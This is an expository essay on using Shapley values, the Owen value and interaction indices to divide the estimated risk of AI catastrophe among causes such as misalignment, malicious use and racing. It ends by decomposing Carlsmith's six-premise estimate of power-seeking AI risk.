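Catastrophe risk has one clear advantage over inequality, which is that its numerical values mean something beyond the ranking they give. Chantreuil and Trannoy acknowledge that dividing an index makes sense only if its values have such a meaning. Squaring the Gini index would not change how it ranks income distributions, but in the three-person example with equalising, it would reduce the share of allowances from 6.3% to 5.0%. Nothing about the incomes shows which version of the index is correct.

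Probability has a natural scale, since a risk of 20 points is twice as likely to end in catastrophe as a risk of 10 points and, at equal severity, doubles the expected number of deaths. An analyst might still prefer the hazard scale, −ln(1 − p), on which independent dangers add up exactly. In the AI example, using it would change the shares only slightly, from 50% to 49.0% for misalignment, from 25% to 25.3% for malicious use, and from 25% to 25.7% for racing. The difference would be greater if the total risk were much higher.

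The strangest results in the income data arise because the Gini index is divided by total income, which shrinks when income sources are removed. A small source can then look very important when it is the only one left. Catastrophe probabilities also avoid this problem, because they have no such denominator. Misalignment alone produces 4 points of risk and malicious use alone produces 2, and removing the other dangers doesn't inflate either figure.

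Choosing a reference state is at least as hard for AI as for income. For income, the two obvious candidates are zero and the average across people. An analyst can't set racing to its average across worlds, because there is only one world.

Suppose that "removing" racing in the AI example means returning to a slower pace that already carries half of the extra risk. Without full-speed racing, misalignment would then produce 7 points of risk instead of 4, and misalignment with malicious use would produce 14 instead of 8. If removing either of the other causes still means eliminating it, the Shapley shares compare as follows:

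| Reference state for racing | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A slower pace | 12 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Racing's share falls by half and the other two rise, even though developers are racing just as hard as before and the risk of catastrophe is still 20 points.

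## Grouping and splitting causes: how categories change the shares

A misaligned system is dangerous only if it has the wrong goals and enough freedom to act on them. An analyst could therefore list misalignment in the AI example as two causes, wrong goals and freedom to act, each harmless without the other. Nothing about the world changes. Every combination of dangers carries the same risk as before, and removing either half does exactly what removing misalignment did. But the Shapley shares change:

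| Cause | Misalignment listed as one cause | Misalignment listed as two causes |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10 | 12.33 (6.17 for each half) |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.17 |
| Racing | 5 | 3.5 |

Misalignment now accounts for 62% of the risk instead of 50% because the method divides each surplus equally among its members. Misalignment and racing used to get 3 points each from their joint surplus of 6. That surplus now has three members, so the two halves of misalignment together get 4 points and racing gets 2. Racing loses more than malicious use because all of its points come from shared surpluses, while malicious use keeps the 2 points it produces alone.

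Splitting a cause can also lower its share. Suppose the analyst lists two misaligned systems, either of which would produce all of misalignment's risk without the other. Together they get only 7.7 points, while malicious use rises to 5.8 and racing to 6.5. If each system instead carried half of misalignment's risk in every combination, the two would get 10 points together and the other shares would stay as they were before the split. So splitting a cause may raise its total share if the parts produce risk only together, lower it if they can replace each other, or leave it unchanged if their risks add up.

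### Why changing the rule doesn't help

No rule can always give a merged cause the sum of its parts' shares if it also divides the whole total and ignores the causes' names. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) prove this in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*. Their proof uses a game with three players, who can stand for dangers A, B and C. A and B each carry 1 point of risk alone, and C carries 2. A and B together carry 4 points, A and C carry 3, B and C carry 3, and all three carry 6.

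Merging A and B leaves one danger of 4 points and another of 2, with a total of 6. Merging two of three identical, independent dangers of 2 points each would give the same result. Each of those three must get 2 points, so A and B must get 4 between them, and A must get 2. Merging B and C instead leaves A with 1 point and the merged danger with 3, again with a total of 6. Merging three of four identical dangers would give the same result if each carried 1 point and there were no surplus until all four were present, when the risk jumps to 6. Each of those four must get 1.5 points, so A must get 1.5, which contradicts the 2 points required by the first merger.

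The proof still works if each cause adds at least as much risk when more of the others are present, as in the AI example.

*Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations* (Platz and Østerdal, 2010) considers a different kind of change, in which the number of players stays fixed but some of them form a partnership and contribute only when all the partners are present, like the two halves of misalignment. Only one symmetric rule ensures that a group never gains by forming or dissolving a partnership. That rule gives every player an equal share, including players who contribute nothing, so it is unsuitable for describing where a risk comes from.

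### Keeping groups together: the Owen value

The alternative is to specify which causes belong together before calculating the shares. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to do this in 1977. His method, the Owen value, averages each cause's share over every order of removal in which the members of each group come one after another.

If misalignment and racing form one group and malicious use is on its own, four of the six orders in the AI example remain:

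| Order of removal | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, racing, malicious use | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing, misalignment, malicious use | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Malicious use, misalignment, racing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Malicious use, racing, misalignment | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Average (Owen value) | 9.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The two excluded orders put malicious use in the middle, where it got 2 points in one and 4 in the other. Leaving them out raises its average from 5 to 6.

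Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, describe the same calculation as using the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within each group. Misalignment and racing account for 10 points as a group, malicious use accounts for 2, and the surplus from combining the group with malicious use is 8. The group gets its own 10 points plus half the surplus, or 14. Within the group, each member first gets what it would have received against malicious use if the other member had been missing, which is 5 points for misalignment and none for racing. The group gets the remaining 9 points only because both members are in it, and splitting these equally gives misalignment 9.5 and racing 4.5.

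There is also a formula in terms of surpluses, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025) give in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*:

The Owen value splits the surplus of each combination of causes equally among the groups that have a member in that combination, then splits each group's portion equally among its members in the combination. A cause's Owen value is the sum of its portions over all the combinations that include it.

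Each surplus is first divided equally among the groups involved, and each group's part is then divided equally among its members involved. Putting the two halves of misalignment in one group therefore restores the original shares. The halves together get 3 points instead of 4 from the 6-point surplus with racing. Across all the surpluses they get 5 points each, or 10 in total, and malicious use and racing return to 5 each. This works for any group, because a group's total always equals the Shapley value it would have if the groups were the players.

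The protection doesn't extend to other members of the same group. If misalignment and racing form one group and the analyst splits misalignment into its two halves, malicious use keeps its 6 points, but misalignment's total rises from 9.5 to 11 and racing falls from 4.5 to 3. Chantreuil and Trannoy describe the same limit for incomes. In one of their examples, labour and capital income form one group and two kinds of welfare benefit form the other. Labour income lowers the Gini index in most combinations, so its contribution is negative. When the analyst merges the two benefits, labour's Shapley contribution shrinks from −0.057 to −0.014, while its Owen contribution stays at −0.043. Splitting labour income could still change capital's Owen contribution.

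Chantreuil and Trannoy mention a remedy, which is to nest groups within larger groups. An analyst could put the two halves of misalignment in a subgroup inside the larger group, and racing would keep its 4.5 points, though someone would still have to decide how to arrange the groups.

### Where does racing belong?

Writers on AI risk have drawn several such trees. Grey and Segerie, who separate amplifiers such as racing from the dangers they worsen, say that theirs is one possible scheme among many, and mention others that ask whether humans or AI systems cause a risk, or whether anyone intends the outcome. Each of these criteria produces a different grouping of the three causes in the AI example:

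| Criterion | Causes that share a group | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend the catastrophe? | Misalignment and racing | 9.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Do humans or AI systems cause it? | Malicious use and racing | 11 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Is it a danger in itself or an amplifier? | Misalignment and malicious use | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| No groups (Shapley value) | None | 10 | 5 | 5 |

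All three criteria are reasonable, but racing matters less than malicious use under the first, equally under the second, and more under the third. An advocate could make racing look important just by giving it its own category.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a different list of six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. A race between governments would probably come under geopolitical risk, but a race between companies has no obvious place. The list also splits loss of control into two entries. If these were separate risks that simply add up, splitting them would not change their combined Shapley share. If either could cause the same catastrophe without the other, their combined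 share would be smaller than that of a single loss-of-control entry.

Neither classification was designed to divide up a probability. Grey and Segerie chose their categories partly to show where interventions might work, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit into any single category. Overlapping categories are a minor inconvenience when explaining the subject, but the Owen value requires every cause to be in exactly one group, so an analyst who uses it has to settle cases that the classification leaves open.

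### Categories as equals

In the table, every cause gets its largest share when it is the only one in its group. Misalignment gets 11 points alone and 9.5 when it shares a group, while malicious use and racing each get 6 alone and 4.5 when they share one. The Owen value satisfies the same axioms as the Shapley value, except that two narrower conditions replace symmetry. The first gives equal shares to causes in the same group that always add the same risk. The second gives equal totals to groups that always add the same risk, regardless of how many causes each group contains.

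The effect is easiest to see when a catastrophe requires all three causes. The Shapley value gives each a third of the responsibility. If two of them are grouped together, those two get a quarter each and the third gets half. In bargaining this seems perverse, because people usually join forces to get more. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga trace the observation to Harsanyi and call it the Harsanyi paradox. Causes don't choose to be grouped, so the result isn't unfair to them. But the paradox shows that the shares depend on assuming that categories count equally, which nobody has argued for in the case of AI risk.

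Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study two alternatives that weight each group by its number of members. With misalignment and racing in one group, malicious use then gets 4.7 points instead of 6. But these weights bring back the original problem. If the two halves of misalignment form a group, the group has a weight of 2 and gets 12.33 points, the same as the halves got without grouping. This agrees with a general result of Kalai and Samet, which Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite, about groups whose members can only act together. An analyst has to decide whether to count categories or listed items, and both counts depend on how somebody wrote the list.

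### When grouping makes no difference

The Owen and Shapley values are the same if every cause is in its own group or if all the causes are in one group. They are also the same for any grouping when no surplus involves more than two causes, because both rules split a pair's surplus in half whether or not the pair shares a group. Grouping therefore doesn't matter when economists measure inequality by the variance, which has no surpluses larger than pairs.

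In the AI example, grouping changes only how the 6-point surplus from all three causes together is divided. A cause gets half of that surplus when it is alone and a quarter when it is grouped with one of the others, which accounts for the whole 1.5-point difference between its highest and lowest shares in the table. The effect would probably be greater with a realistic list, because more causes allow more combinations of three or more. It would be small if the dangers of AI interacted mainly in pairs, but nobody has the data to establish whether they do.

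Averaging over the groupings gives back the Shapley value. In the AI example, the three ways of pairing causes give misalignment 9.5, 11 and 9.5 points, which average 10, while malicious use and racing average 5 each. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, state a theorem by Casajus that this always happens if the probabilities given to the groupings don't depend on how the causes are labelled. The Shapley value is therefore a sensible default for someone who has no idea which causes belong together. It doesn't help someone who is unsure whether misalignment is one cause or two, because the theorem assumes a fixed list of causes.

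### Groups with a basis in the world

A defender of the Owen value can reply that some groupings aren't arbitrary. The two halves of misalignment belong together because neither adds any risk without the other. He and colleagues call such players mutually dependent, and an analyst can check for this in the risk function without any opinion about categories. No two of the three original causes are mutually dependent. For example, racing adds nothing without misalignment, but misalignment still adds 4 points when there is no racing.

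However, the test can't distinguish two halves of one cause from two separate causes that depend on each other. In the earlier example, the attacker and the unguarded AI model that the attacker must steal also depend on each other. Most people would still list the attacker and the model's poor security separately, because different people are responsible for them and different measures would address them. The reason for separating them therefore has to come from outside the risk function.

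The reason for grouping causes could come from policy. Audoly and colleagues recommend groups for inputs that move together, such as all the prices in an economic model. Suppose that a single licensing body would end racing and misalignment at the same time. A programme against malicious use could not come between them, so it would be reasonable to exclude the orders in which it does. This justifies the group's total of 14 points better than it justifies the division into 9.5 and 4.5. If the body can only remove both causes at once, the policy gives no basis for dividing the total between them. If it can remove them one at a time, a programme against malicious use could come between them, and the reason for excluding those orders no longer holds.

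Causes could also be grouped by the institution that handles them. Casajus and Kohl describe the groups behind the Owen value as bargaining blocs, and agencies competing for a share of a budget resemble these quite closely. Each agency would want its total to stay the same when another agency reorganised its own work, and the Owen value guarantees that. But the shares would then depend partly on how the government is organised. Suppose one agency handles misalignment and racing while another handles malicious use. If the government moved racing to a third agency, racing's share would rise from 4.5 points to 5 and misalignment's from 9.5 to 10, while malicious use would fall from 6 to 5, even though malicious use had become no less likely.

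## Reporting joint risk instead of splitting it

The attacker and the unguarded AI model in the earlier example create 10 percentage points of risk only in combination, and the Shapley value gives each 5 points. Suppose instead that two developers each plan to release a dangerous system, and that either release alone would create the whole 10 points. The Shapley value also gives each developer 5 points, even though stopping one developer would prevent none of the risk, while removing the attacker would prevent all of it.

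Equal shares hide such differences in real data too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, sorted the inputs of machine-learning models by whether each acts on its own, has a stronger effect in combination with the others, or duplicates them. SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, gave some pairs of inputs nearly identical scores. On eight real data sets, the two inputs acted in different ways in 45% to 57% of these pairs.

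With four or more causes, the shares can also hide which causes work together. Suppose A and B jointly create 10 points of risk, C and D jointly create another 10, and none of the four creates any alone. Each gets a share of 5 points. If A works with C and B works with D instead, the shares are the same, and removing any one cause still prevents 10 points. But removing both A and B prevents 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) calculates how fast this loss of information grows with the number of causes. Describing the risk function for ten causes takes 1,023 numbers if the risk without any of them is zero. Even combined, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and all similar rules that treat the causes alike provide the equivalent of only 91.

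### One number for each pair

The alternative to splitting a joint effect is to report it separately. The Shapley interaction index, for which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens provided axioms in 1999, does this for any set of causes. For a pair i and j among n causes, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula as

index of i and j = sum over all sets S without i or j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)].

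The first bracket is a weight that averages over all orders, as the Shapley value does, but with i and j treated as a single cause. The second is the amount by which j's presence changes what i adds to S. With only two causes, the index is v(both) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none). For the attacker and the unguarded model, the index is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +10. For the two developers, it is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10.

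In the three-cause AI example, the index is the average of a pair's extra risk without the third cause and its extra risk with it:

| Pair | Extra risk without the third cause | Extra risk with the third cause | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and malicious use | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Misalignment and racing | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Malicious use and racing | 0 | 6 | 3 |

*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the axiom that gives these numbers their meaning. A pair's index is one cause's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is absent. Racing has a Shapley value of 9 points in a world that always contains misaligned systems and 0 in a world without them, so its index with misalignment is 9. For malicious use the two values are 7 and 2, so its index with misalignment is 5.

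*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) interprets a positive interaction index as meaning that two players complement each other, a negative one as redundancy, and zero as independence on average. A negative index can also mean that one player blocks the other's effect. Suppose a danger creates 10 points of risk unless a shutdown mechanism is present, and the mechanism itself creates none. Their index is 0 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −10, the same as for the two interchangeable developers. Oh tested whether the two cases could be told apart, using functions whose logic was known. Interaction values alone never distinguished an input that duplicated another from one that another had switched off. Labels that also used each input's effect alone and in context identified both kinds in about three quarters of cases.

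The indices also don't add up to the risk due to interactions, which is 14 of the 20 points. The three pairs' indices sum to 17 because each includes half of the 6-point surplus from all three causes together, so that surplus is counted as 9 points. The overcount can be much larger with more causes. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that when an outcome requires all n causes, the pairs' indices add up to n/2 times the total risk, or five times the risk with ten causes.

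### Indices that add up to the total

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to remove this inflation. The analyst first chooses the largest combination to report. If the limit is pairs, each single cause gets only the risk it produces alone. Each pair gets its own interaction surplus plus an equal share of the surplus from every larger combination that includes it. In the AI example, the three causes form three pairs, so each pair gets 2 of the 6 points of surplus from all three causes.

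Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this gives too much to the largest combinations on the list and too little to everything below them. Their own index assigns numbers to single causes and pairs so that, for any set of causes S, the numbers for all the causes and pairs within S add up to approximately v(S). They choose the numbers that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors across all sets, while requiring an exact fit when no cause is present and when all are. With single causes only, the same weights produce the Shapley value.

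| | M | U | R | M and U | M and R | U and R | M, U and R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction surpluses | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Shapley values and pair indices | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 | – | 37 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | – | 20 |
| Faith-Shap | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 9 | 3 | – | 20 |

Another way to make the numbers add up is to keep the Shapley interaction index for pairs and subtract half of each pair's index from the Shapley values of its two members. The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes as a revival of the original index, do this when interactions are limited to pairs. With three causes, this always gives the same result as Faith-Shap, but with more causes the two can differ.

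Faith-Shap gives racing −1 point, even though racing never lowers the risk in this example. The number is therefore not a contribution that anyone could point to in the world, only a coefficient in an approximation. As an approximation it works well:

| Causes present | Actual risk | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by Shapley-Taylor | Predicted by Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
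| U | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| M and U | 8 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| M and R | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| U and R | 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| M, U and R | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Faith-Shap is off by at most 1 point, while the Shapley values are off by as much as 8. All of Faith-Shap's error comes from the three-way surplus. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the index reproduces the function without error when no interaction involves more causes than the chosen limit.

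### Choosing among the indices

The choice of index can change the sign of an interaction. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so the whole group produces 5.5. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, the Shapley-Taylor index gives it +0.1, and the Shapley interaction index gives it 0. A pair's interaction is +1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more are. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each possible number of other people, from zero to nine, and these amounts happen to average to exactly zero.

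Tsai and colleagues explain that the standard Shapley axioms no longer single out one index once they are extended to interactions, so each proposal needs a further condition. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, regard choosing an attribution method objectively as an open problem. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, still call the choice of index "an understudied problem" and recommend starting with the question one is using the numbers to answer.

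The most useful question for risk is how much the other causes should influence a reported interaction, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) ask in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. A "pure" interaction measures how two causes interact when no other cause is present, a "full" one measures this when every other cause is present, and the Shapley-type indices lie in between. For misalignment and racing, the pure interaction is 6 points and the full interaction is 12.

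Full interactions suit a world in which all the dangers already exist. Suppose any two of three dangers would be enough to create 10 points of risk. If the third danger is absent, the other two create risk only together (an interaction of +10), but if it is present, either of them is enough (−10). The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find such zeros unexpected, because the outcome depends entirely on combinations. Their index gives each pair 3.3 points instead, but a positive number is also misleading when all three dangers are present, because removing one prevents none of the risk while removing two prevents all of it. The full interaction of −10 describes that situation correctly.

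The full interaction between two causes is also the amount counted twice when their attributable fractions are added. The fractions for misalignment and racing add up to 30 points, but removing both causes prevents only 18, so their full interaction is 12 points.

### What ten causes would cost

A complete table of v(S) has 2ⁿ rows for n causes, or 1,024 for ten. If an expert needed five minutes to estimate the risk in each row, ten causes would take about 85 hours. Reporting fewer numbers doesn't necessarily save any of this work:

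| Report on ten causes | Numbers in the report | Risk estimates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 10 | 1,024 |
| Shapley values and pair indices | 55 | 1,024 |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 55 | 1,024 |
| Every combination, v(S) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pure effects of single causes and pairs | 55 | 56 |
| Full effects of single causes and pairs | 55 | 56 |

An analyst who has calculated exact Shapley shares therefore already has the complete table and could publish it without further calculation. Sampling reduces the number of evaluations, but it can still take hundreds or thousands. To explain a language model's verdicts on 15-word film reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 evaluations for an acceptable estimate of Faith-Shap, 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. A computer can run a model that often, but a panel of experts on AI risk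 would give up before answering that many questions.

The raw interaction surpluses and the table of v(S) can each be calculated from the other, but the table is better to publish because errors accumulate in the surpluses. Suppose each estimate in the table has an independent standard error of 1 point and the risk without any of the causes is known to be zero. The surplus of three causes combines seven estimates and has a standard error of 2.6 points. The surplus of ten causes combines 1,023 estimates and has a standard error of 32 points, which would be larger than almost any plausible value of the surplus.

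Stopping at pairs needs only 56 estimates, but it matters which 56. An analyst could start from a world without the dangers and estimate the risk with each danger alone and with each pair. In the AI example, adding up these effects would predict a total risk of 14 points instead of 20, because it leaves out the three-way surplus. Starting from the present world and removing one or two dangers at a time gets the total right. Assuming no larger interactions would then give a risk of 6 points instead of 0 for a world with none of the dangers, but few people need to know that figure. It also seems easier to imagine today's world without one or two of its dangers than a world with only racing.

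### What a reader could use

For three causes, a report can print all eight values of v(S), and readers can answer more questions with them than with any of the indices. For ten causes there are 1,024 values, which nobody would read. Even the 45 pairwise interactions among ten causes may be too many. There is little evidence on how people read interactions, and it is discouraging. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a program that calculates these indices, warns that displays of larger interactions could overload users and lead them to misinterpret the results. In a user study reported in *FINCH* (2025), all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, yet all of them struggled with a graphical display of interactions, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. A policymaker reading a risk report would probably do no better with a list of Faith-Shap coefficients.

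Part of the trouble is that an "important pair" can mean two things. Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because each of them matters individually. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) separates measures of a group's value from measures of its synergy, and counts the Shapley interaction index among the latter. In the AI example these lead to different pairs:

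| Pair | Prevented by removing each separately | Counted twice | Prevented by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and malicious use | 18 and 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Misalignment and racing | 18 and 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Malicious use and racing | 10 and 12 | 6 | 16 |

Misalignment and racing interact most strongly, but removing misalignment and malicious use together prevents the most risk. A report that showed only the interaction indices would rank the wrong pair first for a reader who wanted to know which two dangers account for most of the risk. The last column avoids this problem, and readers can understand it without game theory. The figures are for complete removal, which may not be possible.

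Someone who only wants to know whether the dangers compound needs even less detail. Naudot and colleagues describe measures that depend only on how many players are present, not on which ones. In the AI example, the average risk is 2 points with one danger present, 6.7 with two and 20 with all three. These averages fit in one sentence of a report, although calculating them requires the complete table.

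For ten causes, the practical choice is to report the present risk, how much of it removing each cause would prevent, and how much removing both causes would prevent for each pair that overlaps heavily. For the two developers, this means reporting that stopping either one alone prevents nothing and stopping both prevents 10 points, which takes hardly more space than reporting a share of 5 points each.

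## Dividing an estimate built by multiplying premises

One well-known estimate of the risk from AI needs only six numbers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The systems he has in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true:

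| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
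| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The multiplication is valid even if the premises aren't independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

Carlsmith treats the numbers as rough. Low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.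 He didn't give new probabilities for the premises with either later figure, so only the 2021 estimate can be divided among them.

### One sixth each

Suppose the premises are the causes, and removing a premise makes it false. Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate covers only futures in which all six premises are true, so any set of five or fewer premises has a risk of zero. The whole 5.1 points is therefore a single interaction surplus among all six. The Shapley value gives each premise a sixth of it, or 0.86 points.

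The split is equal whatever the premises' probabilities. Premise 6, which Carlsmith thinks is almost certain, gets the same share as premise 3, which he thinks is more likely false than true. If the systems he describes arrived tomorrow, premise 1 would become certain and the estimate would rise to 7.9%, but each premise would still get a sixth of it.

Each premise's share depends only on how many premises are listed. Premise 3 contains two claims, that misaligned systems are much easier to build and that they look attractive to deploy. Listing these separately makes seven premises, each with a share of one seventh, so the two claims together get two sevenths (28.6%) instead of one sixth (16.7%). Splitting a cause can change its share in any Shapley calculation, but the number of causes is not usually the only factor.

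People write the argument with very different numbers of premises. Carlsmith compresses it into three in an appendix, so an equal split would give a third to the first, which is about whether the systems will be possible. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* multiplies probabilities for eleven claims that a person must reject to expect doom, so the first, that human-level AI isn't coming soon, would get an eleventh. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found that an argument typically has four to seven premises and occasionally as many as 15. For 76% of conclusions, at least one premise was implicit. An analyst who wrote out an implicit premise would lower the equal share of every other premise without learning anything about AI.

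### What happens when a premise is false

The zeros in this calculation arise because the estimate counts only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, and they are not forecasts that catastrophe would otherwise be impossible. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premises were false. Someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak, and less capable systems than he describes might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require the branch without the specified catastrophe to stay in the total unless someone explicitly assumes that its probability is zero.

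A more realistic v(S) would therefore include the risk that remains when a premise is false, but that risk can't be calculated from Carlsmith's six numbers. He estimates how likely premise 4 is if the first three are true, but not how likely it is if premise 2 is false. A full description of six yes-or-no premises takes 63 probabilities: one for the first premise, two for the second (one for each outcome of the first), four for the third, and so on. Some of the 63 would be meaningless, such as the probability of strong incentives to build something impossible, but Carlsmith gives no estimate for most of the others.

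One of them can be worked out. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gives 35% to the alignment premise without assuming strong incentives. He explains that he lowered it from 40% because weaker incentives would make misaligned systems less attractive to deploy. If x is the probability of premise 3 when the systems are possible but the incentives are weak, then

0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x,

which makes x 15%.

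Suppose premises 4 to 6 keep their combined probability of 24.7% when incentives are weak. The total risk is then 5.6%, because it now includes catastrophes that happen despite weak incentives. Without strong incentives the risk would be 2.4%, so the attributable fraction of strong incentives is 57%, instead of the 100% that the earlier calculation assumed. But Carlsmith considers premise 4 likely, partly because strong incentives would tempt people to deploy misaligned systems. If nobody would deploy them without such incentives, the fraction is 100%. So even if weak incentives don't make the later premises more likely, any figure between 57% and 100% is compatible with what he published.

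The 15% also can't be precise, because it is a missing probability inferred from small differences between rounded guesses. The three-premise version gives 4.6%, less than the 5.1% from six premises, even though it covers every future that the longer version does and some others. To be consistent, its last premise would need a probability of at least 22.6%, but Carlsmith gives 20%. This inconsistency hardly affects his conclusion, since both products round to 5%.

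Even an exact figure might not apply to every way premise 2 could fail. Carlsmith doubts premise 2 mainly because planning and strategic awareness may turn out not to be useful for many tasks, and the 15% is for a world where they aren't. If a government taxed systems with these abilities heavily, that would also weaken the incentives to build them, but the systems would be as useful as before, and the probability of premise 3 might be quite different.

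Treating the premises as independent would be a poor way to calculate shares, even though it would fill in all the missing numbers. Carlsmith says that premise 4 becomes much more probable once premises 2 and 3 are assumed, so his 65% can't also be its probability when they are false. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is convenient for examining the argument but would cause the same problem if used to calculate shares.

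### Starting from certainty

The missing probabilities are not needed if the reference state of each premise is that it is certainly true. Carlsmith gives each probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true, so setting some of them to true doesn't change the later probabilities. The probability of catastrophe for any combination is then the product of the probabilities of the premises that remain uncertain. It is 100% when every premise is certainly true and 5.1% when every premise has Carlsmith's probability.

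This divides something else, however. The shares now explain the fall from 100% to 5.1%, and the usual way to calculate them is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

−ln(0.051) = 0.43 + 0.22 + 0.92 + 0.43 + 0.92 + 0.05 = 2.97.

Each premise gets its own term divided by the total. The ordinary Shapley value can also divide the fall of 94.9 percentage points, and the two methods give similar results:

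| Premise | Probability | Share if removal makes it false | Logarithmic share from certainty | Ordinary Shapley share from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 16.7% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 16.7% | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 16.7% | 30.9% | 29.5% |
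| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

So the reference state matters far more here than the logarithms do.

Premise 6 gets 1.7% because Carlsmith barely doubts it, even though there would be no existential catastrophe without it. Premises 3 and 5 get the most because he doubts them the most. A larger share means that a premise gives him more reason to expect no catastrophe, not that it is a greater source of danger. If he came to think alignment much harder and raised his probability for premise 3 from 40% to 80%, the risk would double to 10.3%, but the premise's logarithmic share would fall from 30.9% to 9.8%.

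These shares stay the same when a premise is split into smaller claims. If premise 3 were split into one claim with a probability of 80% and another with 50%, the two together would still get 30.9%, and the other premises would keep their shares. The first premise gets 13.9% in Carlsmith's three-premise version, close to its 14.5% in the longer one.

The protection depends on people giving consistent probabilities, and Carlsmith worries that they don't. Forecasters may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. Suppose someone added a seventh premise that was certain but cautiously gave it 90%. The estimate would drop to 4.6%, and the new premise would get 3.4% of the explanation for the low result. Carlsmith adds that a short list has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

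### What the logarithms change

Lowering premise 3 from certainty to 40% reduces the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if it is done first, but by only 7.7 points if the other five premises are already at Carlsmith's values. In both cases the probability of catastrophe is multiplied by 0.4, so its natural logarithm falls by 0.92. Because each premise changes the logarithm by the same amount in every order, its Shapley value on the logarithmic scale is the logarithm of its probability.

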